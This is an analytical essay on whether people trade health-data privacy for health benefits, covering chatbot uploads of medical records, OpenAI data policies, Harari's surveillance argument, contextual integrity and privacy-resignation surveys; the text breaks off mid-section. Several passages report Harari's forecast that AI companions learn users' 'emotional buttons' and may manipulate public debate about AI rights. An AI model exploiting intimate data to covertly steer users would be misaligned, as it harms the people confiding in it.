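# How readily people trade privacy for health benefits, and what this means for AI access to intimate data

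## What is traded, with whom, and how willingness is measured

Health data is information about a person's body, illnesses, treatment or genes, whether it is in a medical record, an app or a conversation. Medicine has always depended on people disclosing it. Now that chatbots answer medical questions, much of it also goes to AI companies, and this has revived an old dispute about how much privacy people will give up for better health. In that dispute, people often treat three claims as one, though any of them could be true without the others: that people hand over their data readily, that AI companies accumulate it, and that it makes AI systems better at manipulating people.

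*People are uploading their medical records to AI chatbots* (The New York Times, 2025) describes one such exchange. Mollie Kerr, a 26-year-old New Yorker living in London, saw in her patient portal that blood tests had shown hormone imbalances. Too scared to wait for her doctor, she pasted the full report into ChatGPT. It replied that the results "most likely" pointed to a pituitary tumour or a rare condition linked to such tumours. Her doctor agreed to order an MRI, which found no tumour.

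### What changes hands

Kerr gave up a single lab report. A full medical record is more to give up, because it covers years and includes doctors' notes as well as measurements. A genome stays the same for life and also describes parents, siblings and children. For this reason, Daniel Susser, in *Pandemic surveillance*, a chapter on the ethics of tracking disease, doubts that the decision to disclose such information belongs to one person alone. A smartwatch collects biometric data (measurements of the body such as heart rate) all day without any further decision by the wearer. A worry typed to a chatbot may contain no measurements, but it tends to include context, such as a job, a marriage or a fear. According to *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), that context is often missing from what people disclose elsewhere. Health and biometric data together become intimate data when they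 reveal a state that the person has not chosen to disclose, such as a pregnancy or a low mood.

What people get in return varies just as much. Kerr wanted advice about herself and got it within moments. A patient who lets a research project use her record usually helps people who fall ill later rather than herself. Others share their data for money or an insurance discount. Someone who would upload anything to get a diagnosis may still refuse to do so for a gift card, so "willing to share health data" means little unless we know what was offered.

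The custodian is the body that holds the data and decides who may use it. After the upload, Kerr's results had two custodians: her clinic and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The difference matters in the United States because HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, binds hospitals and insurers but not the companies behind the popular chatbots. Bradley Malin, a professor of biomedical informatics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, told The New York Times that people who upload records are "basically waiving" their legal rights to medical privacy, which leaves them with whatever protection the company chooses to offer. European law goes further and, according to Susser, holds third parties that buy and sell personal information to the same standards as those who collected it.

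The primary use of health data is the care of the person it came from. Every other use is secondary, such as a researcher going through old scans, a drug company looking for customers, or a ministry planning hospital beds. Secondary uses can also fall outside medicine. Susser gives the example of Singapore, where the police used COVID-19 contact-tracing data for law enforcement. Kerr's question to ChatGPT was close to a primary use, though no clinician was involved. If OpenAI trained a model on the conversation, that would be a secondary use.

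Custodians can either wait for a person to agree before using their data (opt-in) or use it unless the person objects (opt-out). OpenAI does both, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. It may train its models on individuals' ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out, but does not train on business customers' data unless they opt in. The opt-out covers only new conversations, and if a user rates a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down even after opting out, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. According to OpenAI's *Data usage for consumer services FAQ*, the same rules apply to files and images as to typed text, so they also cover a photographed lab report.

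Data can still identify someone after the name is removed, though people often assume otherwise. Identifiable data contains a name or something that leads to one, while anonymised data should not be traceable to anyone. A few of the patients who spoke to The New York Times had redacted their names and removed hidden file information before uploading. Rainu Kaushal, who chairs the department of population health sciences at Weill Cornell Medicine, warned that this might not be enough, because sufficiently detailed records can sometimes point to a person without a name. For example, an age, a postcode and a rare diagnosis may fit only one resident of a town. How anonymous a file is therefore depends on what else its reader can look up.

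### Asking people and watching them

Researchers measure stated willingness by asking people what they would share, in a survey or a hypothetical choice. They measure revealed willingness by observing what people share or withhold when the choice has real consequences.

A discrete choice experiment measures willingness to share data better than a simple survey question such as "Would you share your health data for research?", which vaguely describes one fixed situation. Respondents repeatedly choose between described options, or accept or reject them, while researchers systematically vary the features to estimate how much each one affects the choice. *Preferences of the Public for Sharing Health Data* (Viberg Johansson, Bentzen and colleagues, 2021) reports such an experiment in the United Kingdom, Norway, Iceland and Sweden. Each respondent accepted or rejected 16 situations, which specified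 who had collected the information, who wanted it now, why, and whether anybody would review the transfer. Each situation also specified whether the person would be told nothing, be told about the sharing, be told and allowed to opt out, or be asked for consent in advance.

The arithmetic behind the method is short. The researchers estimate a number for every level of every feature, higher if it makes people likelier to accept. For any situation they add up the numbers that apply and call the sum V. The predicted share of people who would accept is then

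acceptance = 1 / (1 + e^(−V))

A sum of 0 predicts that half will accept, a sum of 1 predicts about 73%, and a sum of −1 about 27%. A feature's importance is the difference in value between its best and worst levels. Readers can use these numbers to work out, for example, whether a right to opt out would make up for an unpopular recipient.

However refined the survey design, respondents can agree to share data without running a risk, or refuse without losing a treatment. Respondents in Sweden, Norway and the United Kingdom received €1.50 for completing the questionnaire, and no hospital released a record because somebody clicked "accept".

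Behaviour has consequences, but it is harder to interpret. Kerr told The New York Times that she knew the information was sensitive, but was "not getting any answers from anywhere else". Robert Gebhardt, 88, who has uploaded 15 years of medical records, said that anybody who wanted to know about him could find out anyway, and that he had reconciled himself to it. Stephanie Landa, 53, used to redact her test results painstakingly, but stopped when her cancer prognosis meant she no longer really cared. A count of uploads would include all three as people who chose to share, without distinguishing their reasons.

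Default settings also make willingness harder to measure. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a feature that lets American users connect their medical records and fitness data to the chatbot. At the launch in July, ChatGPT asked by default before it used this data. Since September, according to OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT*, new connections follow the user's general setting for plugins, which starts at "Allow low-risk actions". A user who never opened the settings menu would appear to have chosen to be asked first if they connected in July, but to allow low-risk actions if they connected in September.

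People may also not know what they are sharing. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) gives a fictional example, inspired by real chat logs, in which a user mentions an age, an occupation and a cognitive symptom in one conversation, and ChatGPT's saved memory keeps these details for future conversations. The user neither asked for this nor knew about it, so it would be odd to say they willingly shared the details beyond the first conversation.

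These weaknesses matter for the privacy paradox, the reported gap between people's expressed concern for privacy and their readiness to give up data. Behaviour reveals a preference only to the extent that the person understood the choice and had another option, so it isn't automatically more reliable than a survey answer. The two measures must also concern the same flow of data. Someone who tells a doctor everything but objects to an advertiser knowing any of it is consistent, at least according to the theory of contextual integrity, which judges a flow of information by the norms of the setting where the person gave it.

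### Three kinds of AI access

Training a model on health data adjusts the model's internal numbers over many examples until its outputs fit them better. The finished model does not store a lab report as a file that somebody could find and delete, but it may retain traces of the report. Karni Chagal-Feferkorn, who works on AI and privacy at the University of South Florida, told The New York Times that if one person uploads medical data, a future model could leak it to someone else who asks about that person. OpenAI replied that it trains ChatGPT not to learn or reveal such information. Chagal-Feferkorn accepts that this reduces the risk but doubts that any safeguard could remove it.

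Giving a model data during a conversation doesn't change those internal numbers. The model reads the data along with the question before it answers. Kerr supplied data by hand, while Health in ChatGPT automates this for users in the United States who connect their records. OpenAI says more than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT. With the user's permission, ChatGPT can compare a new test result with earlier ones, or take a dietary restriction into account when it suggests a restaurant. If memory is on, details from the chat can affect later chats. OpenAI deletes synced records within 30 days after a user disconnects the source, but anything already in the chat history stays until the user deletes it.

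Only the company's own rules keep conversations out of model training, and the company can change those rules. In July 2026, OpenAI stated that it did not train its foundation models on conversations that used connected records, whatever the user's settings. The 19 November 2026 version of OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* still rules out training on the synced records themselves, but it now allows OpenAI to improve its models with conversations that refer to them, depending on the user's settings. Someone who connected a record in July therefore agreed to a narrower use of their data than the notice permits in December.

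A system can also infer health from data that nobody thought of as medical. In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) recount a 2017 newspaper report, based on a leaked document, that Facebook could work out from posts, pictures and online activity when young people felt "stressed", "anxious" or "useless". Facebook called the report misleading and said the features were meant to help marketers understand how people express themselves, not to target advertisements. Whatever the purpose, no teenager had to share a health record for this. Surveys about sharing medical records are therefore very weak evidence of whether people would accept such inference, and someone who refuses every health app may still be subject to it.

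### Persuasion and manipulation

Susser and colleagues use the Facebook case to ask what manipulation is. They classify influence by how it affects the other person's decision-making. Persuasion, in their narrow sense, offers reasons or incentives that the person can inspect. In their example, the manager of a car dealership wants her sales team to work longer hours. She argues that shoppers stay out later on long summer days, so working late would improve the team's odds of earning commission. The team can check the argument and turn her down. If she threatened to sack them, she would be coercing them. Coercion leaves people no acceptable alternative, though they understand what is happening.

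On this account, manipulation is hidden influence. Suppose you plan to spend the evening drinking, though you agree that you shouldn't. Your friends know you worry about your weight. Without telling you their plan, they share articles about the calories in alcohol where you are likely to see them, and you decide not to drink. The articles can all be true, and the decision is good by your own standards. Susser and colleagues still count this as manipulation, because your friends steered your decision covertly and you had no chance to weigh their plan as you would an open attempt to influence you.

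They then describe manipulative practices as hidden, aimed at a weakness in how people make decisions, and targeted at particular people. Strictly, a practice only has to be hidden to count as manipulative, but targeting makes it more effective. Targeting draws on personal data because anyone who wants to exploit a weakness must first find out what it is.

Other philosophers think manipulation can happen in the open. Moti Gorin describes an employee who competes with a coworker, a recovering alcoholic, for a promotion and openly tries to make her relapse. Susser and colleagues reply that because the coworker knows what is happening, she is either coerced or moved by bad reasons, rather than manipulated. That is hard to accept when the influence works through an addiction, as influence based on health data often could. To cover such cases, manipulation is better defined as influence that works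 by hidden means or by exploiting a weakness, in contrast to persuasion by reasons the person can inspect.

Both sides of that dispute can still accept another part of the account, that an attempt to manipulate someone succeeds only if it affects their decision, and that only successful attempts count as manipulation. A company that holds intimate data may have the means to manipulate people, but we can learn whether the data gives it any extra power over their decisions only by measuring the effect.

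Personalisation, which means adapting a message to data about its recipient, can be used to persuade or to manipulate. A chatbot that suggests a different diet because the user's cholesterol rose across their last two blood tests, and tells them so, is persuading. An app that waits until the user's watch has recorded a bad night, then offers sleeping tablets without mentioning the watch, is trying to manipulate.

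## The case that people will give up privacy for health

In March 2020, as governments were starting to track phones to slow the coronavirus, the historian Yuval Noah Harari published "The world after coronavirus" in the Financial Times. He warned that the epidemic might be the tipping point in a battle over privacy that the public was already losing. The Business Standard's *Crafting a way out* quotes him as saying that people who have to choose between privacy and health "will usually choose health". Harari called the choice a false one but still expected people to face it, and he thought the privacy they gave up would let governments and companies steer their feelings.

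The prediction that people will give up privacy for health predates the pandemic. WAMC's *biometric data and the rise of digital dictatorship* (2018), a commentary from an American public radio station, reports that Harari had asked whether people would willingly hand their biometric data to a central processor. In WAMC's summary, he answered "possibly", if their health depended on it. They might also do it because they lived in a dictatorship and had no option, but then they would hardly be doing it willingly.

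### Harari's warning

In the essay's thought experiment, a government makes every citizen wear a bracelet that measures body temperature and heart rate around the clock. Its algorithms detect an infection before the wearer notices it and identify whom the wearer has met, so the government might stop an epidemic within days. But in *I'm not against surveillance per se*, Harari reasons that emotions are biological phenomena, as fever is, so a device that can detect a fever can also detect anger, joy or boredom. According to DataEthics' *Asking People to Choose Between Privacy and Health is a False Choice*, he concluded that governments and companies with such data could manipulate feelings and sell people anything, "be it a product or a politician".

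Harari calls this "under-the-skin" surveillance. The "over-the-skin" kind records where people go, whom they meet and what they watch. Harari thinks the difference matters a great deal. In a DW interview, *The biggest danger is not the virus itself* (April 2020), he said that a list of the articles someone reads gives a rough idea of their politics and personality. If the observer also has the reader's heart rate and blood pressure during each article, he said, "you can know what I feel every moment".

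Two months before the essay, he had put the idea to the World Economic Forum in Davos as an equation. Harari (2020), in *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full*, gives it as

B × C × D = AHH

where B is biological knowledge, C is computing power, D is data and AHH is the "ability to hack humans". To hack someone, in his sense, is to understand them better than they understand themselves and so be able to predict and manipulate their decisions. Nobody can put numbers into this equation, but the multiplication signs do make a point. If any factor is close to zero, so is the product, however large the others are. That is how Harari explains why neither the Gestapo nor the KGB managed it: they wanted to know what everyone was thinking, but they lacked the biology and the computing power. He expects some governments and companies to have all three factors soon. At Davos he asked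 his audience to imagine North Koreans wearing compulsory bracelets in twenty years' time. In the March essay he set the same scene in 2030.

### The five premises

Harari doesn't number his steps, but the argument needs five premises:

1. People share data about their bodies when their health is at stake.
2. The data accumulates with governments or companies that are able to exploit it.
3. The data reveals emotions and weaknesses.
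4. Whoever knows a person's emotions and weaknesses can influence what that person does.
5. Rules will not prevent this use.

An argument with five premises can sound more certain than it is. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, all five together would have a chance of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Each premise also needs its own evidence. Even if everyone in a survey agreed to share their records, that would not show whether a person's mood can be inferred from their pulse.

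Harari bases the claim that people share data when health is at stake mostly on everyday observation. In CBS News' *Yuval Noah Harari on the power of data, artificial intelligence*, a 2021 television interview, the presenter Anderson Cooper mentioned that he wore a tracker for his heart rate and sleep and did not know where the information went. "You wear the KGB agent on your wrist willingly," Harari replied. Cooper said he thought the tracker was benefiting him, and Harari agreed. This example illustrates the premise better than the bracelet in the thought experiment, which nobody chooses to wear. Israelis did not choose the surveillance that Harari criticised in his essay either. Their prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, introduced it by emergency decree after a parliamentary subcommittee had refused, and it used technology built for fighting terrorists. Because the government could compel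 people, it did not need them to prefer health to privacy. To test the premise, we have to ask what people say they would share, what they do when they are free to refuse, and whether they withdraw their consent once they learn more.

Whether health data accumulates is a separate question, because people can share a great deal without any one body holding it all. Harari gave DW an example from contact tracing. A central authority can gather everyone's movements and warn those who have been near an infected person. Alternatively, two phones can exchange signals as their owners pass, and one can later alert the other, without any authority learning who met whom. People get the same warning either way, but only the first system builds up a store of data that somebody could exploit. The premise that data will accumulate therefore depends on how health data travels, particularly whether records,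 wearables and conversations feed the same AI systems. It also depends on how much a custodian can infer about people who never shared anything, since those inferences could let data accumulate even if many people refused to share.

Harari's boldest claim is that the data reveals emotions. In Nautilus' *Yuval Noah Harari Is Worried About Our Souls*, an interview about his book *21 Lessons for the 21st Century*, he said that anger can be diagnosed in the same way as flu. A system that monitored someone's heart, brain and blood pressure could rate their anger at 6.8 on a ten-point scale, even while they denied being angry. The comparison overstates what the sensor can do, because a flu test detects a virus, whereas a fast pulse can come from anger, excitement or climbing stairs. Harari's own argument suggests combining the pulse with a record of what the person was reading or watching at the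 time. That may narrow the possibilities, but experiments are needed to show by how much, preferably on people going about their ordinary lives.

Companies might be able to learn some intimate facts without any sensor. Harari told CBS News that he came out as gay at 21, that it should have been obvious to him at 15, and that Facebook or Amazon could now detect this about a teenager from patterns in their behaviour. His example supports the idea that companies can know people better than they know themselves, but because it concerns a lasting trait that shows in years of activity, it does not support the idea that a bracelet can follow people's feelings from minute to minute.

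Harari illustrates how knowledge about people becomes influence over them with two neighbours who have opposite prejudices. One dislikes immigrants, and a propagandist sends him a fake story about an immigrant gang raping local women. The other thinks everyone who opposes immigration is a fascist, and she is sent a fake story about right-wing fanatics killing immigrants. Each believes the story because it fits a fear the propagandist has discovered. This is manipulation, since the propagandist covertly exploits a weakness, but it only strengthens what both neighbours already believed. Harari also makes the wider claim that data lets someone sell us any product or politician. That requires changing what people do, which is harder. Supporting it would take experiments that compare messages tailored to each recipient with the best single message for everyone.

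Harari uses an example from Israel to support the claim that rules will fail. Israel declared a state of emergency during its 1948 war of independence and never declared it over, and many of the measures adopted then are still in force. Temporary measures, he wrote, "have a nasty habit of outlasting emergencies", and a government that has beaten one epidemic can always say that it needs the data for the next. Singapore's use of contact-tracing data for policing is a similar case.

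Yet he doesn't think failure is certain. He told Nautilus that "we can definitely regulate the new technologies", and told DW that public pushback can stop a politician who goes too far. To CBS News he proposed three rules: whoever gets a person's data should use it to help that person, not to manipulate them; any increase in surveillance of individuals should come with more surveillance of companies and governments; and nobody should concentrate all the data in one place. The last premise is therefore the one he hopes to make false. It is best read as a forecast of what happens if nobody acts, and the way to test it is to ask what public backlashes have achieved and whether people can have the health benefit without the exposure.

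### How chatbots change the warning

Harari wrote the essay before people could talk to a capable chatbot about their symptoms. By August 2026 he was warning about AI companions. According to 凤凰网's *《人类简史》作者赫拉利：现在就应抵制赋予AI权利* (2026), a Chinese news report on his appearance in a podcast by The Economist, he said they learn a user's personal history and, over hours of conversation each day, find out which "emotional buttons" to press. He added that such a system might write better than Shakespeare, and that its intimate knowledge and skill with language would together make it extremely persuasive.

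This version of the argument requires far fewer assumptions than the bracelet example. Users describe their feelings in words, so the system does not have to infer them from a pulse. The data also does not have to pass from a device maker to a propagandist, because the system that receives the confession also writes the reply. But users may have told the companion about their loneliness because they wanted it to respond, so a reply is not manipulative merely because it draws on the confession.

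Harari's view of who might manipulate people has also changed. At Davos, he feared a twenty-first-century Stalin and companies with something to sell. In the podcast, he feared that AI systems would manipulate the public debate about whether they should have rights. In The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), a conversation recorded in London in October, he described AIs as agents that make their own decisions, not as tools. He still said that AI "can do a lot of good in medicine", but he opposed the race to build superintelligence.

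All this is still a forecast. OECD's *Yuval Noah Harari Warns of AI Manipulation in Rights and Policy Debates* (2026), an automated entry in a database of AI incidents, classes the August warning as a hazard, meaning that harm is plausible but has not yet occurred.

### What economists infer from behaviour

Some economists would accept Harari's claim that people will choose health over privacy, but their reason makes it much less alarming. They give more weight to choices than to survey answers, so they conclude from the privacy paradox that people who hand over their data for very little must value privacy very little, whatever they say.

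Let v be what keeping a piece of data private is worth to someone, and b the benefit offered in return for it. If the person understands the offer, accepting it means that v is no greater than b, and refusing it means that v is at least as great as b. Someone who lets a free game track their location has accepted a small b, so their v must be small too. By this reasoning, the privacy paradox is hardly a paradox. People do care about privacy, but only a little, and they can express that concern in a survey without giving anything up. Strict privacy laws would then make people lose services or pay higher prices for protection they would not have chosen.

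People who would give up their records for a diagnosis may refuse to do so for a gift card, because the health benefit can be enormous. They may therefore trade privacy for health even if they value privacy highly. Harari's argument requires only that people will make this trade. Showing that they place little value on privacy would require evidence from trades with small benefits, such as experiments that offer people modest sums for their data.

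The value v also leaves out anything that people do not know they are giving up. Cooper knew that his tracker recorded his heart rate. If Harari is right, it may also have recorded his moods, and a wearer who has never considered that cannot have valued it. The economists and Harari can therefore disagree about whether Cooper made a good bargain, because the economists assume that he knows roughly what the data is worth to him, while Harari thinks he has no idea what others could do with it.

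### Lives lost to unused data

The hopeful version of the case treats the same readiness to share as an opportunity. Harari partly agrees. He told CBS News that biometric data could help create "the best health care system in history", and he declined to condemn Israel's exchange with the drug company Pfizer. Earlier that year, his own government had given Pfizer health data about its citizens, without their identities, in return for priority access to the company's COVID-19 vaccine. Harari said that new medicines need medical data and that "it's not all bad".

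*The other side of the coin* (Jones, Laurie and colleagues, 2017) uses case studies from several countries to examine "harm due to non-use", the harm caused when health data is left unused. Its starting point is that breaches and misuses of health data often carry penalties, while harm from non-use gets little attention and is hard to establish. If a hospital leaks records, the victims can complain and a regulator can impose a fine, but if a hospital refuses to release records and a researcher gives up on a study, the patients whom the study might have helped never learn of it. A cautious official who compares only the visible risks will therefore refuse too many requests for data.

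Medical Xpress (2017) describes how privacy concerns in the United States led data holders to remove records about substance misuse from research datasets. Substance misuse was associated with more than 60,000 deaths a year in the country, and without the records researchers might have to delay or abandon work on it. Nobody knows how many of those deaths the missing research would have prevented, and it may have been none. But one in a thousand is a plausible guess, and at that rate withholding the records would have led to about 60 deaths a year, which is a lot of harm to accept for a precaution.

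Advocates of wider data use have attributed thousands of deaths and billions of pounds of public spending to unused data. These totals are subject to the same uncertainty, and they tend to leave out the benefits of confidentiality. Someone with an addiction may seek treatment only because they trust the clinic to keep it private. If they stay away, they go untreated and researchers have no record of the treatment to study.

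In this example, the data holders withheld the records, and the patients may have had no objection to sharing them. Harm from non-use is therefore a reason for custodians to release more data, but it isn't evidence that patients are willing to let them.

### The duty to share

Some ethicists argue that patients ought to be willing to share their health data for research, even if they are not. In *Consent and the ethical duty to participate in health data research* (2018), Angela Ballantyne and Owen Schaefer build on an older argument that people have a moral obligation to take part in medical research.

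That older argument has two main parts. The first is a duty of rescue: if you can spare others serious harm with little sacrifice, you should. Volunteers in a drug trial may give up their time and risk side effects, but people whose existing records are used in a study don't have to do anything. If the custodian protects the records well, each person risks little and later patients may benefit greatly, so the duty is easier to defend for data than for trials. The second part is fairness. Nearly everyone who sees a doctor benefits from what medicine learned from earlier patients, and someone who accepts those benefits but refuses to contribute is relying on others to do so.

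The usual view is that researchers should ask people before using their identifiable data unless asking would be impractical. Ballantyne and Schaefer think the duty to take part justifies more research without explicit consent. For some studies, they think ethics committees should consider whether the research serves the public good and whether the researchers have engaged the public and are open about what they do, rather than whether consent is practical.

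If people with an addiction refuse to share their records more often than others, a dataset built only from those who agreed will contain too few of them, and its results may mislead doctors about the patients who most need help. But these patients also stand to lose the most. A record of heroin use, unlike one of a broken wrist, can lead to someone losing a job or custody of a child. Critics of campaigns that urge people to share data because it saves lives similarly complain that the appeal comes most easily to people with little to fear from exposure. If the duty to share depends on the risk being small, it is weaker for people who face a larger one.

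Having a duty also doesn't mean that others may enforce it. Most people think they should give something to charity, but few would let a charity take money from their bank account without asking. A defender of the duty can point out that the state takes taxes without individual consent. But taxpayers can vote out the government that spends their money, so the comparison works better for a public health service than for a private company.

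The main objection is that the arguments from rescue and fairness justify sharing data only for medicine, not for whatever else a custodian might want to do with it. The rescue argument gives patients a reason to help researchers find out which drug prevents strokes, but no reason to help an advertiser find out who is anxious about having one. Under the fairness argument, patients who have benefited from medical research owe something to medical research, but not to an advertising business that happens to hold medical data.

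This doesn't rule out companies altogether. Pfizer makes money from vaccines that also benefit the people who take them, so a profit motive alone doesn't cancel the duty of rescue. The duty depends on whether the use is medical, which is hard to settle for a general-purpose chatbot. A model trained on conversations about health may give better answers to the next person with the same symptoms, which is the kind of help the duty requires. But the same model also writes sales emails, and a patient can't contribute data to one ability and withhold it from the other unless the company keeps the two apart.

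The hopeful case depends on the premise that Harari wants to make false. The argument for a duty to share health data is serious if rules can restrict that data to medical uses. Otherwise, people who give their data to medicine are also giving it to whoever wants to influence them, and they have a good reason to refuse.

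## The case that willingness is conditional, resigned or falsely framed

Several critics think that most people's willingness to share their data depends on who gets it and what for. Someone might give her records to a cancer researcher but not to an advertiser, so asking only whether she would trade privacy for health leaves out what she cares about most. Others think that many people who hand over their data have given up on refusing, or that people have to choose between privacy and health only because institutions set it up that way. Harari himself holds the last view.

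### Who receives the data, and on what terms

Helen Nissenbaum of Cornell Tech developed contextual integrity, the theory that a flow of information should be judged by the norms of its setting. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes a flow by five features: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the terms of transfer. The terms might require the recipient to keep the information confidential, pay for it or have a warrant. Changing any one of the five features can make people resent a flow they would otherwise accept.

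People who say that privacy must give way to health usually take privacy to mean that information is not shared. By that definition, patients lose some privacy every time they visit a doctor. Nissenbaum defines privacy as the appropriate flow of information, so a patient who describes a rash to a doctor has not given up any privacy. She makes the same point about tenants who show a landlord their finances and taxpayers who declare their earnings.

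Suppose a clinic in the United States sends a patient's hormone results to an endocrinologist. A month later the patient connects her medical record to ChatGPT, and the clinic's system sends the same results to OpenAI.

| | First flow | Second flow |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The clinic | The clinic |
| Recipient | An endocrinologist | OpenAI |
| Subject | The patient | The patient |
| Type of information | Hormone levels | Hormone levels |
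| Terms of transfer | In confidence, for treatment, under HIPAA | At the patient's request, under OpenAI's terms |

The results are equally sensitive in both flows, so a rule based on sensitivity alone would treat them alike. But only the first flow fits the old expectation that medical staff keep patients' secrets, and HIPAA doesn't protect OpenAI's copy, just as it didn't protect Kerr's upload. The patient may be happy with both, but we can't infer that from her acceptance of the first.

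Nissenbaum allows that a new flow of information can be acceptable. She compares it with the established practice by asking whose interests it serves, how it affects values such as freedom and fairness, and whether it supports the purposes of the setting. Those purposes matter a great deal in medicine, because patients who fear that their results will reach an employer may lie to their doctors or stay away. The same reasoning can count against a patient's wishes, as when a doctor reports an infection to public health officials. A chatbot could pass this test if its answers helped people get well and the company used the data for nothing else.

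The five features leave out how the information is used, which matters for AI. OpenAI is the recipient whether it uses the hormone results to answer the patient's question or to train a model. Nissenbaum reports that her collaborator Anupam Datta urged her to add use as a further feature, and that she was increasingly persuaded.

A data flow can also be lawful and still lack public acceptance. In *The social licence for research* (2015), Pam Carter, Graeme Laurie and Mary Dixon-Woods use this idea to explain why care.data, an English scheme to share family doctors' records, ran into trouble. They argue that obeying the law doesn't earn a social licence. Patients also need good reasons to trust the people in charge, confidence that their doctor's role hasn't changed, and a clear sense that the scheme serves the public. By this account, people who rejected the scheme may not have objected to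 medical research.

Barbara Prainsack, a political scientist at the University of Vienna, focuses more on what a society should offer people than on what they expect. *Data solidarity* (2022), which she wrote with colleagues, argues that governments should make it easier to use data where the public value is high and the risk low, and forbid uses that carry serious risk without such value. People harmed by a permitted use should get help even if nobody broke the law, and companies that profit from people's data should give some of the profit back. In the case of the hormone results, whether the patient clicked "agree" would then matter less than whether anyone else benefits and who looks after her if something goes wrong.

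A critic can reply that companies sometimes change norms. Asking ChatGPT about symptoms is already so common that it may soon become a norm. A theory that favours established norms could then be used to justify whatever companies had made routine. Nissenbaum acknowledges a similar criticism, that practices often become established because they suit the powerful. She answers that her comparison of interests, values and purposes can expose a bad norm as well as a bad innovation. It can, but people have to make that comparison, and they will disagree about how much a quick answer is worth to a frightened patient. Data solidarity has the same difficulty, because somebody has to decide what counts as public value.

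Sensor data is even harder for a theory based on norms to handle. Nissenbaum compares data to a food chain, in which companies infer richer information from simpler data. Mouse clicks and GPS coordinates seem to mean nothing on their own, so no norm covers them. The same is roughly true of one pulse reading, although a year of readings may reveal an illness. Someone who doesn't know what her watch discloses can't set conditions on sharing that information.

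Economists who judge people by their choices would also point out that conditions are easy to state. If people say the recipient matters but upload their records to whoever asks, the recipient can't matter much to them. The next group of critics explains the uploads differently.

### Sharing without agreeing

Digital resignation is wanting control over one's data while believing that one can't have it. For *The Tradeoff Fallacy*, Turow, Hennessy and Draper surveyed 1,506 American internet users by telephone in early 2015. Of these, 84% wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online, and 65% had come to accept that they had little. The researchers classed the 58% who agreed with both statements as resigned. When they averaged each respondent's answers to three statements about trading data for benefits, only 21% accepted such deals.

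The interviewers then asked respondents whether they would let their usual supermarket collect information about all their grocery purchases in exchange for discounts. Although few supported such trades in principle, 43% said they would accept. Of those who accepted, 57% were resigned and 32% supported trade-offs. Turow and colleagues concluded that people who give up their data are more likely to do so out of resignation than after weighing the pros and cons.

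The best evidence against this argument comes from Turow and colleagues' own data. Resigned people made up 58% of the whole sample and were no more common among those who took the discount than among everybody else. The published percentages imply that about 42% of resigned people accepted, compared with 44% of the rest. About 66% of people who supported trade-offs accepted, compared with 37% of everyone else. Turow and colleagues themselves report that the statistical relationship with accepting various supermarket discounts was −0.01 for resignation and 0.56 for belief in trade-offs.

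The measure of resignation is also loose. If 84% of people agree with one statement and 65% with another, about 55% will agree with both even if the two answers are unrelated. The observed 58% is barely higher, so although many people hold both opinions, the overlap is weak evidence that resignation is a distinct state of mind that drives what they do.

About two-thirds of those who accepted the supermarket discount did not support trade-offs, which counts against the view that people share data because they find the bargain fair. Acceptance of the same discount also fell from 43% to 21% when interviewers said that the supermarket would use people's shopping to infer their health status or a relative's. That drop fits the view that willingness is conditional better than it fits resignation or indifference to privacy, though nobody had to give up a real discount.

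Resignation seems to have spread since, reaching 74% according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Americans Don't Understand What Companies Can Do With Their Personal Data*. *Americans Can't Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data* (Turow, Lelkes and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2022 survey of 2,014 American adults, in which 80% said they had little control over what marketers could learn about them online. Most respondents in 2022 answered online rather than by telephone, which may account for some of the rise. Facebook paid for the survey with an unrestricted grant, though the conclusions are unfavorable to the industry.

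Ignorance was as widespread as resignation. In the 2022 survey, 82% did not know that HIPAA leaves exercise and fertility apps free to sell users' data to marketers; 45% said they didn't know, and 37% answered incorrectly. Turow and colleagues argue that valid consent requires people to understand what a company does and to believe that they can refuse. Most Americans fail at least one of these tests, so the researchers conclude that clicking "agree" doesn't make the data collection legitimate.

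Some people aren't resigned when they share data with a company, because doing so can keep a secret from someone they know. *The Privacy Paradox II*, a Brookings Institution paper presented by The Living Library, argues that critics overlook this benefit. People may be more anxious to hide things from friends, neighbours or parents than from a company. A teenager who asks a chatbot about a sexually transmitted infection may be protecting the privacy that matters most to her.

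### What one choice reveals

The legal scholar Daniel Solove (2021) attacks the inference from behaviour to values more directly. In experiments on the privacy paradox, people judge the risk of giving particular data to a particular recipient, but when they talk about their concerns, they mean privacy in general. Solove calls it "a leap in logic" to go from the risk decision to the general value. He thinks there is no paradox to explain, so he rejects both of the usual responses to it: the economists' claim that behaviour is the best measure of what people value, and the claim that we shouldn't trust behaviour because biases and manipulative design distort it.

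The payment a person accepts for sharing information can be far below the value he places on keeping it secret. Suppose a man would pay $10,000 to keep his epilepsy from his employer, and he thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a pharmacy's loyalty scheme will reveal it. His expected cost of joining is $1, so he joins for a $2 coupon. An observer who concluded that he values the secret at no more than $2 would be wrong by a factor of at least 5,000. The economists' rule still holds, since the benefit he accepted was larger than the cost he expected, but that cost depended mostly on his guess about the odds.

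*The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) tested whether people make such choices because an immediate reward tempts them to neglect later harm, or because they are uncertain about the risk. The results pointed to uncertainty, so Cofone favours rules that make the risks of data collection easier to assess. But in the 2015 survey, people who knew more about marketers' practices were more likely to take the supermarket discounts and more likely to be resigned. Better information may therefore not make people refuse more often, particularly if they learn that refusing achieves little.

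Solove's argument also applies to evidence that privacy advocates like. If accepting a coupon doesn't show how much someone values privacy, neither does refusing one. Legislators still need some evidence to decide how much cost and inconvenience a protection justifies. They can learn very little from one choice, but would learn much more from many choices made by the same people in different settings, with a clear view of the risks.

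### One patient's attempt to opt out

Those choices are informative only if people can refuse. The privacy researcher Alex Rosenblat tried to find out whether they can. In The Markup's *MyChart and a major hospital said I could opt out of sharing* (2026), she describes seeking a second opinion at University Hospitals, a large non-profit hospital system in Ohio. The paperwork said the hospital would share her data through Care Everywhere, a network run by the software company Epic, and through a separate exchange in Ohio. It also said the hospital would own any photographs, audio or video it took of her and could use them for any lawful purpose.

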